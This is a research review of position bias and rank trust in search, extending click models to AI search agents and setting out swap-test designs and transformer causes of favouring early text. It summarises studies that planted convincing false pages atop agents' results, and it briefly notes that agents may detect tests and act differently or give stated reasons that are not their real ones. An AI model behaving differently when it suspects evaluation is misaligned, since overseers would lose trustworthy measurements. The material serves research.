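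Analysts can separate the effect of rank from the effect of relevance without search engines showing every document at every rank. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, studied models that add a score for rank to a score for relevance and convert the sum into a probability. They build on an earlier proof that represents each rank as a dot, with a line between two dots if at least one document has appeared at both ranks for the same query. If the lines connect all the dots, directly or through other dots, the clicks determine every score, apart from a constant that the analyst can fix by convention. Swapping the documents at ranks 1 and 2 in some searches and at ranks 2 and 3 in others is therefore enough to compare rank 1 with rank 3. But if documents only move between ranks 1 and 2, or between ranks 3 and 4, the analyst can't compare the top pair of ranks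 with the bottom pair.

Comparing similar documents can sometimes replace swaps. If the documents at ranks 1 and 4 have nearly the same features, such as how well their words match the query, a model can treat them as about equally relevant. This works only if the features capture what readers care about.

### What swaps still leave open

Swaps show how rank changes clicks, but they don't fully separate looking from trusting. In the trust model, θ always appears multiplied by ε⁺ or ε⁻, so different values can produce the same click rates. In the example, 60% of readers examine rank 2, and those readers click 90% of the relevant results and 10% of the irrelevant ones. The click rates would be the same for any document if 90% of readers examined rank 2 but clicked only 60% of the relevant results and about 6.7% of the irrelevant ones.

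Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that randomised rankings can't provide their model's parameters. They instead used expectation-maximisation on ordinary logs, with a separate program that predicted relevance from the documents' features. The program helps estimate relevance, but the clicks still depend only on the two products. Their finding that people rarely pass over a relevant result they have seen may therefore partly reflect the starting values used in the fitting. The gap between relevant and irrelevant results is more reliable, because the ratio of ε⁺ to ε⁻ at each rank stays the same however the products are divided between examination and trust, though it still depends on estimating relevance correctly.

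An analyst using the trust model can also find trust where there is none if users follow the cascade model, reading from the top and stopping at the first click. Suppose nobody trusts the ranking, and documents A and B have relevances of 0.59 and 0.71. In 1,000 searches with A first, A gets 590 clicks and B gets 291. In 1,000 searches with B first, B gets 710 and A gets 171. B gets 120 more clicks than A at either rank, so the analyst would conclude that at least 419 clicks at rank 1 (590 minus 171) had nothing to do with relevance. In fact, all of them came from relevance. Each document loses 419 clicks on moving down, which is a larger share of A's clicks than of B's only because A then has the stronger competitor above it.

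This error would mostly disappear if each document appeared next to many different neighbours. But it shows that estimating trust correctly requires the right model of how people read the list. Hager and colleagues found a similar problem in simulations. The way the search engine had chosen its rankings didn't matter when their model described readers correctly, but it could make the bias worse when the model was wrong and its errors were related to where documents appeared.

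Recording what people look at would resolve the trade-off between θ and ε. *From Latent to Observable Position-Based Click Models in Carousel Interfaces* (2026) presents a position-based model for pages laid out in rows and columns that uses data on whether the person examined each item. The model can therefore estimate examination directly, and then estimate how often people click the items they have examined.

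Most logs don't contain this information. A click model also normally gives a single best estimate for each quantity, with no measure of how certain it is. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis, 2026) replaces each estimate with a range of possible values, some more probable than others. The range should be wide for a document that few people have seen. A neural network predicts the range from the document's features, so the model can also cover documents that have never appeared in the log. In the paper's experiments, the model captured some of the uncertainty in predictions on new data.

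These ranges are useful, but they are not exact measures of uncertainty. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis point out that fitting could in theory shrink each range to a single value, however little data there was, and they regard the method as a practical approximation. The model also treats examination and relevance as independent. If A is always ranked above B, a lower chance of examining rank 2 would imply a higher relevance for B, and separate ranges can't represent that connection. The model has no trust parameters either, so it can't measure the uncertainty in an estimate of trust.

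### What changes when the reader is an agent

An AI search agent usually gets the whole list of results as text before it decides what to open. This undermines the assumption that readers go from top to bottom and may stop partway. *Rethinking Click Models in Light of Carousel Interfaces* (2025) lists the cascade model, the user browsing model and the dynamic Bayesian network among the click models that rely on top-to-bottom reading. In the cascade model, a click on the third result means the reader never considered the fourth. But an agent that opens the third result usually has the fourth result's title and snippet in its context already.

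Examination is also harder to define for an agent. If it means that the text reached the language model, then θ is 1 at every rank, and the position-based model predicts that order has no effect on what the agent opens. Under the trust model, any effect of order would appear in ε⁺ and ε⁻, and people would read it as trust. But the language model could instead be making poor use of text in the middle of a long input. If examination means that the text influenced the language model's choice, then θ may vary with rank, but the list and the record of openings don't show whether it does.

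A multinomial logit model may be a better starting point for agents. *Position Auctions in AI-Generated Content* (2025), which studies advertising, contrasts the cascade model with this one. In it, the reader considers all the options together and chooses the one they value most, and these values vary randomly from reader to reader. Shuffling the options doesn't change how often readers choose each one. The model would describe an agent with no position bias, and researchers could then measure how far real agents depart from it.

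Click models also usually treat one results page as one session, but an agent's task can span many results pages. An agent may leave a result unopened because it has already read that page or found the same fact on another. A model that assigns each document a fixed relevance to a query can't capture this. An agent may also stop because it has run out of tool calls, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in the Stellenbrook run. The dynamic Bayesian network would have to treat this as either satisfaction or a lack of perseverance.

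The distinction between attraction and satisfaction should carry over better to agents, because an agent also judges a result by its snippet before it reads the page. The notes it writes while searching could help researchers judge whether the page satisfied it, although a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

No published study yet seems to have fitted a click model to the logs of AI agents. Zhou and colleagues recorded openings, but fitting a model to such data would still require the same documents to appear at different ranks. Using a model fitted to people would be risky. Gupta (2025), in *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models*, warns that some methods guarantee a new ranking will be no worse than the old one only if users behave as the click model assumes, and agents break several of those assumptions.

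## When is it reasonable to trust a high rank?

A decent search engine usually puts better pages higher, so a result's rank is evidence of its quality, and readers have reason to take it into account. Click models, by contrast, treat the effect of rank on clicks as a distortion, which analysts must remove to find out which results are relevant.

### A searcher who knows the ranking is imperfect

*Bayesian Rational Search Engine User*, a 2026 paper by Shichao Ma, works out the best way to search a ranked list. In its model, the searcher knows that the engine orders results by relevance plus some random error. Inspecting a result reveals its true relevance but takes a fixed amount of time and attention. The searcher can stop at any point and either take the best result so far or do something else instead, such as ask a friend.

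The searcher doesn't know in advance how good the page of results is, so each result they inspect gives them both a candidate to keep and some evidence about the remaining results. Higher results are better on average, and every inspection takes the same effort and is equally informative about the page, so the searcher does best by starting at the top and working down.

That leaves the question of when to stop. After t inspections, the searcher stops if

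M_t − m_t ≥ α_{t+1} + κ_t

M_t is the relevance of the best option so far, including the outside option, and m_t is the searcher's current estimate of the page's average relevance. Their difference is the lead. On the other side, α_{t+1} is how far the searcher expects a result at the next rank to exceed the page average, and κ_t is an extra margin for the chance that the next result is better than that. This margin is smaller when inspecting a result takes more effort. Both terms shrink as the searcher moves down the list, so the searcher can stop with a smaller lead.

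For example, in the baseline settings of Ma's numerical tests, a page has ten results, whose relevance has a standard deviation of 1 around the page average. The searcher expects that average to be 0, the outside option is also worth 0, and each inspection reduces the searcher's payoff by 0.1. Half the variation in the engine's scores within a page reflects real relevance. By the formulas, the expected relevance of the first result is then 0.94, and the searcher stops after inspecting it if the lead is at least 1.42. The searcher adjusts the estimate of the page average by two-thirds of the difference between the first result's actual relevance and 0.94.

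| Relevance of first result | New estimate of page average | Best option so far | Lead | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.04 | 2.5 | 1.46 | Stop and take the result |
| 1.5 | 0.37 | 1.5 | 1.13 | Inspect the second result |
| −1.5 | −1.63 | 0 | 1.63 | Stop and take the outside option |

A mediocre first result keeps the searcher looking, while a very good or very bad one makes them stop. In the cascade model and related models, a better result can only make stopping more likely.

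### Trust, commit and cut losses

Ma gives three reasons why a searcher stops. In "commit", a result is so good that the searcher looks no further. In "cut losses", a result is so bad that the rest of the list no longer seems worth the effort. In "trust", the searcher decides before looking at the first result not to go past it, because the engine is so reliable that a lower result is unlikely to be enough of an improvement to justify the effort. They still inspect the first result, but only to choose between it and the outside option.

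With the settings above, once about 87% of the variation in the engine's scores reflects real relevance, every searcher trusts the ranking enough not to inspect the second result, whatever the first one is like.

At 87%, the search engine still sometimes ranks a better result below a worse one, but its logs contain no inspections of the lower result that could reveal the mistake. A better ranking therefore leaves less data about lower results, which Ma calls a "winner's curse". This happens even though the searchers are perfectly rational.

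The logs also can't show why someone stopped after one result. They may have been satisfied or disappointed, or may never have intended to look further. A purchase or booking would help distinguish these cases, but most web searches don't lead to one.

### The test on Baidu's logs

Ma tested the approach on search logs from Baidu, using about 1.4 million sessions for training. The logs record which results appeared on each person's screen, and Ma used them to measure how far down the list each person got. Ma then trained a neural network to score documents so that the stopping rule best explained those depths. A second network used the same information about the documents but was trained on clicks, with every unclicked result treated as irrelevant.

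Experts had separately graded results for 6,985 queries. Ma compared the two networks on a standard measure that adds up the grades of the top ten results, giving more weight to higher positions. The network trained on depth scored 9.10 and the one trained on clicks scored 7.60. The best click-trained model in earlier work on these logs had scored 8.48.

However, BM25, the word-matching formula, scored 9.54 without using any data about people's behaviour. Ma points out that experts' grades may differ from what searchers wanted, but this also weakens the evidence that depth is better than clicks, because that evidence relies on the same grades.

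The test is good evidence that we can learn something about relevance from where people stop, but much weaker evidence that people search as rationally as the model assumes. A result can also appear on someone's screen without their reading it.

### When two pages contradict each other

In Ma's model, a searcher who inspects a result learns how good it is. But in a factual dispute, someone can read two contradictory pages in full and still not know which is right, so rank can be useful evidence even after reading.

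Suppose exactly one of two pages is right, and the search engine puts it first 70% of the time. If a reader can't otherwise tell them apart, rank trust (choosing the top page because it's ranked first) is reasonable, because the reader will be right 70% of the time, compared with 50% by tossing a coin.

Now suppose that, with probability q, an outsider manages to place a false page on top. The top page is right only if the outsider hasn't interfered and the engine has ordered the pages correctly:

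P(top page is right) = 0.7(1 − q)

This is 63% if q is 0.1, and it falls below 50% once q exceeds about 0.29. The reader would then do better to believe the second page. But the reader rarely knows q, and someone used to reliable rankings may keep trusting them after manipulation has become common.

Readers usually have evidence besides rank, such as the text of the pages. Without interference, rank favours the top page by odds of 7 to 3. If the text favours the lower page by 3 to 1, the combined odds are 7 to 9, and the reader should side with the lower page. If the text favours it by only 2 to 1, the combined odds are 7 to 6, and the reader should still side with the top page. In the second case, the reader would change their answer if the two pages swapped places, so a swap test would correctly record position bias even though the reader had made no error in reasoning.

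Multiplying the odds like this assumes that the engine and the reader make independent mistakes. If both rate confident writing too highly, a confidently written page gets credit for it twice. This could be a particular problem when one language model ranks the pages and a similar one reads them.

### How informative are real rankings?

*Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough real-world comparison. The researchers put 12,165 yes-or-no questions from real search logs to Baidu, Bing China and Sogou, and simulated a "lazy" user who accepts the first result that gives a definite answer. When this user found an answer, it was right 74% to 75% of the time.

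But the correct answer to 69% of the questions was "yes", so someone who always said "yes" would have done nearly as well. The lazy user was right more than 88% of the time when the correct answer was "yes", but only 32% to 45% of the time when it was "no", which is worse than tossing a coin. A "diligent" user who went with the majority of the first three definite answers did hardly any better on the "no" questions. Language models did much of the labelling, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is large.

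An earlier comparison suggests that stopping early can be sensible even if the top result isn't especially accurate. In *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions*, Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada (2024) simulated the same two kinds of user with 150 health questions and four search engines. The lazy user did as well as the diligent user or better, despite inspecting about two results per question rather than five. Accuracy didn't fall significantly between the first result and the twentieth.

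So the lazy user's success doesn't show that higher-ranked results are more accurate. If results at every rank are about equally accurate, taking the first one saves effort without losing accuracy. But rank is then little help in deciding which of two conflicting results to believe. The extra answers may have helped so little because health pages often repeat each other's mistakes.

Rank can also reflect something other than relevance. *A 'Position Paradox' in Sponsored Search Auctions* (2010) models an advertising auction in which a worse firm may outbid a better one for the higher position. A reader who judged quality by the order of those advertisements would be misled.

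### When is an agent making a mistake?

Whether an agent is wrong to favour high-ranked results depends on how informative the ranking is, how much effort reading more would take, and what other information the agent has.

*Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) gave AI assistants a list of five invented hotels with randomly assigned attributes, and a hotel's position in the list affected their recommendations. This was a fairly clear mistake, because the order held no information about quality and the assistants already had all the details in front of them, so favouring one position couldn't save any reading.

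Even here, an assistant that didn't know the order was random might reasonably have assumed it meant something. Favouring the same positions would be harder to defend if the assistant had been told the order was random.

### Does cheap reading remove the excuse for stopping early?

People can reasonably stop early because reading takes effort. This seems a weaker excuse for a language model, which can process a long list in seconds. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), most language models showed little position bias when choosing from 48 titles in random order, while people showed more. The paper suggests that people may not have explored the whole list. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, also found that AI shopping agents inspect more listings than people do, although the agents still inspect lower-ranked ones less often. (This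 is Yu Ma, not Shichao Ma.)

In Ma's model, when the inspection cost falls from 0.1 to 0.03, the average number of results inspected rises only from 2.2 to 3.7 out of ten. This suggests that making results easier to inspect would reduce position bias without removing it.

Agents do spend money and time on searching and reading. According to *Caesar* (2026), which describes an agent that explores the web, an ordinary article takes about 5,000 tokens and a dense report 20,000 to 25,000. At the paper's price of $1.75 per million input tokens, the article costs about one cent and the report about four. The agent may pay for the same text again at later steps because the text stays in the context. In *PatchScout* (2026), a system that collects web pages on a topic, each search took about 2 seconds and each call to the browsing model about 6.4 seconds.

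These costs rarely justify leaving a contradictory page unopened. If reading a second page raises the chance of a correct answer from 70% to 85%, it is worth one cent to read it if a correct answer is worth more than about seven cents.

Limits on tool calls and context are a better reason to trust a high rank, because opening one page can prevent the agent from opening another. In *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail*, Li and Zhao (2026) had an agent identify scientific papers from descriptions. It used about 800,000 tokens per question, and 234 of 540 runs ended at a context or turn limit. Li and Zhao then required the agent to look inside a paper after each search before it could search again or answer. If the agent didn't choose a paper, the program picked the highest-ranked one the agent hadn't yet tried. The agent made 27% more reading calls but got the same number of questions right,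 133. Li and Zhao ran each version only once per question and couldn't confirm that the underlying model was the same, so the result is only suggestive.

Larger budgets don't always help either. *Programmatic Search Agents* (2026) raised an ordinary search agent's limit from 10 decisions to 50. The agent's success rate stayed between 31% and 39%, while its token use at the final step grew from 31,700 to 141,600. An agent with a different design did better at limits of 20 or more, so how an agent uses its budget matters too.

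An agent can also lose by reading too much. In an exercise from *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026), agents had to pay to inspect options before choosing one. An untrained agent found the leading option early but still inspected all 14. It spent 134 to obtain an option worth about 93, a net loss of 41. Once trained, the agent stopped after eight inspections, spent 27 and chose the same option, for a net gain of 66.

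Whether to trust a high rank depends on whether further reading could change the answer. If an agent has read one page and an unopened result's snippet contradicts it, that result is usually worth opening, even if it ranks lower.

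## How can rank trust be measured in an agent?

An agent's log records which results it opened, but not whether it opened them for their content or for their rank. To find out which, researchers have to change the order of the results and keep everything else the same. Some existing designs do this only partly.

### Counting what the agent opens or cites

The simplest approach is to keep the results in their original order and count how often an agent opens or cites the result at each rank. *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (2025) used a version of this to compare people and language models that wrote answers from ranked documents. The order of their citations only loosely followed the list, with an average correlation of 0.39 for people and 0.29 for the models, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship.

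Researchers can collect such counts from ordinary searches, but the counts can't separate the effect of rank from the quality of the top documents. Human clicks on an unaltered list have the same limitation.

Correcting the log statistically doesn't solve this problem. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Shuyao Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how to estimate which side of a question a fixed set of documents supports, on average, when an agent has opened only some of them. (Yanru Xiao, of the Stellenbrook experiment, is a different researcher.) A good correction gives the same estimate on average whichever order the agent saw, even if the agent read very different documents in each. Comparing corrected estimates therefore can't show the effect of order, and measuring it requires an experiment.

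### Shuffling the whole list

Shuffling a list at random breaks the link between rank and quality. After enough shuffles, every document has appeared at every rank, and researchers can plot how often the agent opens or chooses a document at each rank. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports such a curve for shopping agents. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly defines a model as position-biased if its performance changes substantially with the position of the passage that holds the answer.

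A list of ten results has more than 3.6 million possible orders. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) used only ten of them. It rotated each list, moving the first result to the end each time, so that every result appeared exactly once at every rank. However, rotation keeps most neighbours together. If result B starts just below result A, it stays there in nine of the ten orders. If A is good enough to make the agent stop looking, B will do badly at most ranks, mainly because it follows A rather than because of its rank.

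Averaging over positions can also hide the bias completely. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) gives the example of an agent that always picks the first of two products. If each product comes first half the time, each gets half the choices, and the agent seems to have no preference. Researchers should therefore report results separately for each position.

### Swapping two results

A swap test uses all its runs on one comparison, so it needs fewer runs to detect an effect. Xiao and Yu's Stellenbrook experiment swapped only the positions of the pages supporting the wrong and right answers, so any difference in the agent's answers must have come from the order or from chance.

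Swapping the two pages tests only two ranks. An agent that strongly prefers the first result to the second may treat the second and the eighth alike. Because both pages move at once, an increase in wrong answers could come from the wrong page moving up or the right page moving down. Swapping the wrong page with an irrelevant one, while the right page stays in place, would help separate these two effects.

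### Inserting a false page

Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, wrote a convincing false article for each question and placed it at the top of the agent's first page of search results. GPT-5's accuracy was 65% without the article and 18% with it.

This comparison gives the agent a convincing false article to read and ranks that article first, so an agent that read all ten results and ignored rank might also do worse. Shah and Ozgur suspect that agents rely too much on the top result, but they call this a hypothesis and leave tests of other ranks to later work.

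The control that would separate the two effects is the same false page placed lower. Suppose an agent answers wrongly 20% of the time without the page, 50% with it at rank 10, and 60% with it at rank 1. Then:

60 − 20 = (50 − 20) + (60 − 50)

Inserting the page at rank 1 adds 40 points, 30 from having the page in the list at all and 10 from moving it up to rank 1.

In *EcoGEO*, Ye, Mao and colleagues (2026) ran this control with product recommendations. They invented a product for each shopping question and added a page about it to nine real Google results. On one set of 64 questions, GPT-5.1 recommended the product 50% of the time when the page was at rank 1 and 67% when it was at rank 5 or 10. The agent could hardly have recommended an invented product without the added pages, so comparing rank 1 with no page would have shown an effect of about 50 points, even though the page did worse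 at rank 1 than at the lower ranks. The test varied the rank only in the first search, and later searches could show the agent more pages about the product.

Inserting a page can also change what else is on the list. In an earlier version of their experiment, Xiao and Yu inserted a document at rank 1, and the two conditions showed different sets of documents for 125 of the 200 questions. Claude Sonnet 5's order effect was 29.5 percentage points over all 200 questions, but 13.3 points over the 75 questions with matching sets. Those 75 may have differed from the rest in other ways, but using the same documents in both conditions is safer.

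### A procedure for a swap test

The following procedure combines the swap with the controls above.

1. Write questions with known answers that the model can't have memorised. For each one, prepare a page supporting the right answer, a page supporting a wrong answer, and some irrelevant pages.
2. Build two versions of the first results page. They should have the same titles, snippets and documents, and differ only in which of the two competing pages comes first.
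3. Decide what later searches will return, since an agent that searches again may see the pages in another order.
4. Run the agent on both versions of every question, in separate sessions, with the same instructions and the same limit on tool calls.
5. Run one of the versions again, to see how often the answer changes by chance.
6. Record every search, every opening and the full final answer.
7. To test lower ranks, repeat the procedure with the wrong page further down.

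Four outcomes, adapted from Xiao and Yu's definitions, show how far each page got:

| Outcome | What to record |
|---|---|
| Surfaced | At least one search returned the page |
| Opened | The agent asked for the page's full text |
| Adopted | The agent gave the page's claim as its final answer |
| Declined to choose | The agent didn't name even a leading answer |

If both pages are on a fixed first page of results, both appear in every run that includes a search. Measuring whether a page appears is more useful when the agent's own queries determine the results.

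None of the four outcomes measures how heavily the agent weighed a page. In *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026) estimated this for models that answer from pasted-in documents. They removed different combinations of documents and measured how the probability of the original answer changed. The models often relied on a document other than the top-ranked one. Researchers could apply the same method to the pages an agent has opened.

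Each outcome should cover all the runs, not just those in which the agent opened the right page, because order can affect which runs those are. If an agent opens a page in second place only on difficult questions, a comparison of only those runs will mix the effect of order with the difficulty of the questions.

### The paired contrast

For each question, score the outcome as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. The paired contrast is the average difference between the two orders:

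Δ = (1/n) Σ [Z(wrong page first) − Z(right page first)]

Here n is the number of questions, Z is the score, and the sum is over all questions. The contrast is positive if putting the wrong page first makes the outcome more common.

Suppose the outcome is adopting the wrong answer, and 200 questions give these results:

| | Right page first: wrong answer | Right page first: anything else |
|---|---|---|
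| **Wrong page first: wrong answer** | 44 | 36 |
| **Wrong page first: anything else** | 6 | 114 |

The agent gives the wrong answer to 80 of 200 questions (40%) when the wrong page is first and to 50 (25%) when the right page is first, so the effect is 15 percentage points. Only the questions whose outcome changes affect this figure. The agent gets 36 questions wrong only when the wrong page is first and 6 wrong only when the right page is first, and (36 − 6)/200 is 0.15.

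The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from one sample of questions to another, also depends on those two counts:

√(36 + 6 − (36 − 6)²/200) / 200 ≈ 0.031

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval of about 9 to 21 points. Xiao and Yu use Newcombe's more elaborate formula, which gives almost the same interval here. If order made no difference and each of the 42 changes was equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would happen about three times in a million.

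Using the same questions in both orders makes the estimate more precise. With 200 questions in one order and a different 200 in the other, the same percentages would give an interval of about 6 to 24 points.

The six changes in the other direction may be random rather than a sign that the agent sometimes prefers the second result. Language models can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, which is why the procedure repeats one of the orders. Random changes tend to cancel out in the paired contrast, which keeps the direction of each change, but not in a measure like the "ranking sensitivity" in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, which uses only the size. Averaged over single runs, such a measure would be above zero even for an agent with no position bias.

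The interval also assumes that the 200 questions are independent. Several comparisons from the same question may all reflect something peculiar to that question, so treating them as independent would make the interval too narrow. Song and colleagues avoid this by resampling whole requests, with all their comparisons, and recalculating the result each time.

An interval that includes zero doesn't show that order has no effect, because a small study often misses a real effect. Xiao and Yu treat two orders as equivalent only if the 90% interval lies entirely between −5 and +5 points. That is a good rule, as long as researchers choose the margin before they see the results.

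### Separating the rank number from the order of the text

Swapping search results normally changes both which page is numbered 1 and which text the model reads first. An agent might respond to the number because it indicates which page the search engine rated best. It might also make more use of earlier text for reasons unrelated to search.

Researchers can separate rank trust from the effect of text order by printing a rank number beside each result and varying the numbers independently of the order. The result numbered 1 comes first in the text in half the runs and second in the other half. The figures below are invented, and show how often the agent adopts the wrong page's claim.

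| | Wrong page numbered 1 | Wrong page numbered 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong page first in the text** | 45% | 33% |
| **Wrong page second in the text** | 37% | 25% |

The rank number makes a 12-point difference in either row, and coming first in the text adds 8 points in either column. An ordinary swap changes both at once, so it would show only the combined 20-point difference between 45% and 25%.

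No published study seems to have measured rank trust in an AI search agent. The nearest work on text is *InsertRank* (Seetharaman, Dhole and Bansal, 2025), which asked language models to reorder documents by relevance, with or without each document's score from the word-matching formula BM25. One test also shuffled the documents, keeping each score with its document. On one benchmark, shuffling reduced the quality of Gemini 2.0 Flash's ranking from 0.334 to 0.285, and adding the scores raised it to 0.322. But on a medical benchmark, adding scores to shuffled documents reduced the quality from 0.488 to 0.445. The scores were always genuine, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would trust a false one. The models also didn't search, open pages or answer questions.

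The closest design uses pictures of shop shelves. Kim, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Seeing Like a Shopper*, asked models that can read images to choose from 12 products labelled A to L. Every product appeared at every position, and the letters ran in reading order, in reverse or at random. They then fitted a model that gives each option j a score with three parts:

P(choose j) ∝ exp(label effect + position effect + product effect)

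The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and the probabilities of all the options add up to 1. The three commercial models favoured the letter A and the top of the picture, regardless of the product. For search results, the three parts would be the rank number, the position in the text and the document.

An agent might also prefer a result marked "1" because it favors the symbol, without treating it as a rank. When Kim and colleagues used the labels M to X, the letter M gained far less than A had, so the models seem to have favored the letter A itself more than the first label in a set. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) likewise treats label and position preferences as separate biases in multiple-choice tests. A useful control would print the same numbers but describe them as arbitrary document codes.

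The effect of text order may also include some rank trust. A model that has learned to expect the best search result first could infer rank from the order, even without numbers. A more direct test is to tell the agent in half the runs that the results are in order of relevance, and in the other half that their order is random. If the swap effect is 20 points with the first statement and 11 with the second, the 9-point difference is evidence of rank trust. This difference could underestimate rank trust, because the agent may ignore or disbelieve the statement.

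### Threats to validity

As in the Stellenbrook experiment, an agent can learn a page's claim from the snippet without opening the page. Snippets that describe the topic without giving the answer would avoid this, but real snippets often do give answers, so both kinds are worth testing.

An agent with only three tool calls, as in the Stellenbrook experiment, has little chance to check what it finds. How researchers enforce the limit can also affect the result. Xiao and Yu first checked the limit once per turn, which let models exceed it by making several calls at once, and Claude Opus 5's order effect was 7 points. In the next version they checked it at every call, and the effect was 36 points. No other model's effect changed by more than about 8 points. Running the test with several tool budgets would show whether the bias persists when the agent can read more.

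A model that already knows the answer may ignore the search results, whatever their order. Asking about invented people and events prevents this. Shah and Ozgur also asked GPT-5 each question four times without search and removed any question it answered correctly at least twice. Ideally, each model under test should go through the same check, because theirs covered only GPT-5 and a model can sometimes guess an answer from the question's wording.

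A model that usually declines to choose can't adopt many wrong answers, so its order effect will be small even if order influences what it reads. GLM-5 declined in 89% of Xiao and Yu's trials, and its order effect was under 8 points. Researchers should report how often the agent declines in each order. They also need a rule for scoring hedged answers such as "probably Morrow, though one source disagrees", which Xiao and Yu count as choosing Morrow.

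Researchers often use a language model to grade the answers, and this judge can make errors. Shah and Ozgur used Claude Opus 4.1, which wasn't among the models they tested, as their only judge. Xiao and Yu chose judges from a different model family than the agent, and tested seven judges on 330 answers with known grades. All seven graded at least 96.7% correctly. Some mistakes came from the surrounding software, which had sent the judge only the first 2,000 characters of 342 answers. Regrading those answers in full changed 35 grades.

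The measure of adoption also overcounted. It included any incorrect answer that contained the wrong candidate's full name, even if the answer chose somebody else. An inspection of 155 answers found 20 such errors, and removing them reduced Opus 5's effect from 26 to 23 points.

**Missing runs.** Runs may fail or return nothing more often in one order or on harder questions. Claude Fable 5 returned so many empty answers that only 135 of its 200 pairs were complete. Those pairs gave an effect of 9.6 points. Xiao and Yu then calculated the effect if every missing answer had gone one way or the other, and got a range from −8.5 to +28.5 points, so we don't know even the direction of the effect for Fable.

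A model might detect that it is being tested, because the names are invented, the documents are 17 words long and two of them contradict each other. It might then read more carefully than it would for a real user. A swap test partly controls for this, because both orders look equally artificial and suspicion alone shouldn't favour either page. But the size of the effect could still differ from that in ordinary use. Inserting a false page controls for it less well, because an odd-looking page appears in only one condition.

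Researchers can search the agent's notes for remarks about being tested and ask it afterwards whether it suspected a test, as the Cornell researchers asked their students. Neither check is conclusive, because an agent may not report what influenced it. Realistic pages and longer lists would make the agent less likely to suspect one.

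## Why might a language model favour some positions over others?

An agent may favour the first result because of how its language model is built, what the model learned in training, or both. Researchers can test these causes separately in small models, where they control the design and the training data. Only some of these causes would mean that the agent had inherited rank trust from people.

### How early text gains influence

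Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, a process called attention lets every token take in information from other tokens, giving more weight to those that seem relevant. Models that write text usually also have a causal mask, which lets each token draw only on itself and the tokens before it. Without the mask, a model learning to predict the next token could look at it.

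The mask helps early tokens even when the model gives equal weight to everything it can see. Suppose a text has four tokens, A, B, C and D. In the first layer, A sees only itself, B averages A and B, C averages A, B and C, and D averages all four. D is now one-quarter A. In the second layer, D averages the four results of the first layer, and each of those already contains some of A:

share of A in D = ¼ (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼) ≈ 0.52

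D's original content reaches the second layer only through D itself, so its share falls to ¼ × ¼, or about 6%. The table shows what D consists of after each layer. D's makeup matters because the model predicts the next token from the last token.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Two layers | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Three layers | 72% | 20% | 6% | 2% |
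| Three layers, each token keeping half its content | 38% | 22% | 16% | 24% |

The last row adds a residual connection, a standard part of transformers that carries each token's existing content forward and adds the result of attention to it. The last token now keeps much more of its influence and C has the lowest share, so the shares form a U even with only four tokens.

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of the result in the first three rows. It treats the mask as a graph, with an arrow from each token to every token that can draw on it, and follows the paths through the layers. Attention weights can be tiny but never zero, so every path from the first token carries some influence, and deeper networks have more of these paths. Without residual connections, the first token's share approaches 100% as layers are added,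 whatever the text means.

Position encodings, which mark each token's position, usually have the opposite effect and favour nearby tokens. One kind, ALiBi, lowers the attention between two tokens in proportion to the distance between them. Another, rotary encoding, rotates the numbers that represent each token by an angle that depends on its position. This also tends to favour nearby tokens, but more weakly.

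For the first kind, Wu and colleagues worked out roughly how far back the most influential token is:

x* = t / (e^m − 1)

Here t is the number of layers and m is the strength of the distance penalty. With 10 layers and a penalty of 0.5, the most influential token is about 15 tokens back. Doubling the layers moves it to about 31 tokens back, and doubling the penalty instead moves it to about 6.

Wu and colleagues also trained small networks to find an item in a row of eight and give its label. During training, the right item was equally likely to be in any position. In a test similar to a swap test, the same item appeared in two places, and the researchers switched which one had the right label. Deeper networks favoured the earlier place more strongly, and both kinds of position encoding reduced this preference. So the architecture can produce a position bias even when the training data doesn't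 favour any position.

Two later papers put the residual connection back into the theory. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) measured the connection's strength in each layer of real models and used these measurements to predict how much each token influences the model's next word. Across 30 combinations of model and text collection, their predictions were about 85% closer to the measured influence than predictions without the residual connection. The influence profiles were often U-shaped, with tokens near the start and end of the text having more influence than those in the middle.

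In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) found a U-shaped position bias in networks with random weights, before any training. The bias was almost the same with and without rotary encoding, and its broad shape remained after training. Untrained networks have not been exposed to human writing, so they can't have learned this bias from it.

It is less clear how much this matters for a list of search results. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave to future work the question of how influence on the next word relates to accuracy. An agent's context also normally begins with instructions and a question, so the first search result isn't near the first token. Chowdhury reports that smaller U-shapes appear between boundaries inside a text, such as the breaks between documents. That could help the first result within its list, but this is conjecture. The effect wouldn't be rank trust, because it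 would apply to any text, whether or not a search engine had ranked it.

The position of the question can matter too. In *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026), ten models answered better when the passages came before the question than after it. Agents usually have the less favourable order, because they receive the question before they search.

### What a model can learn from its training

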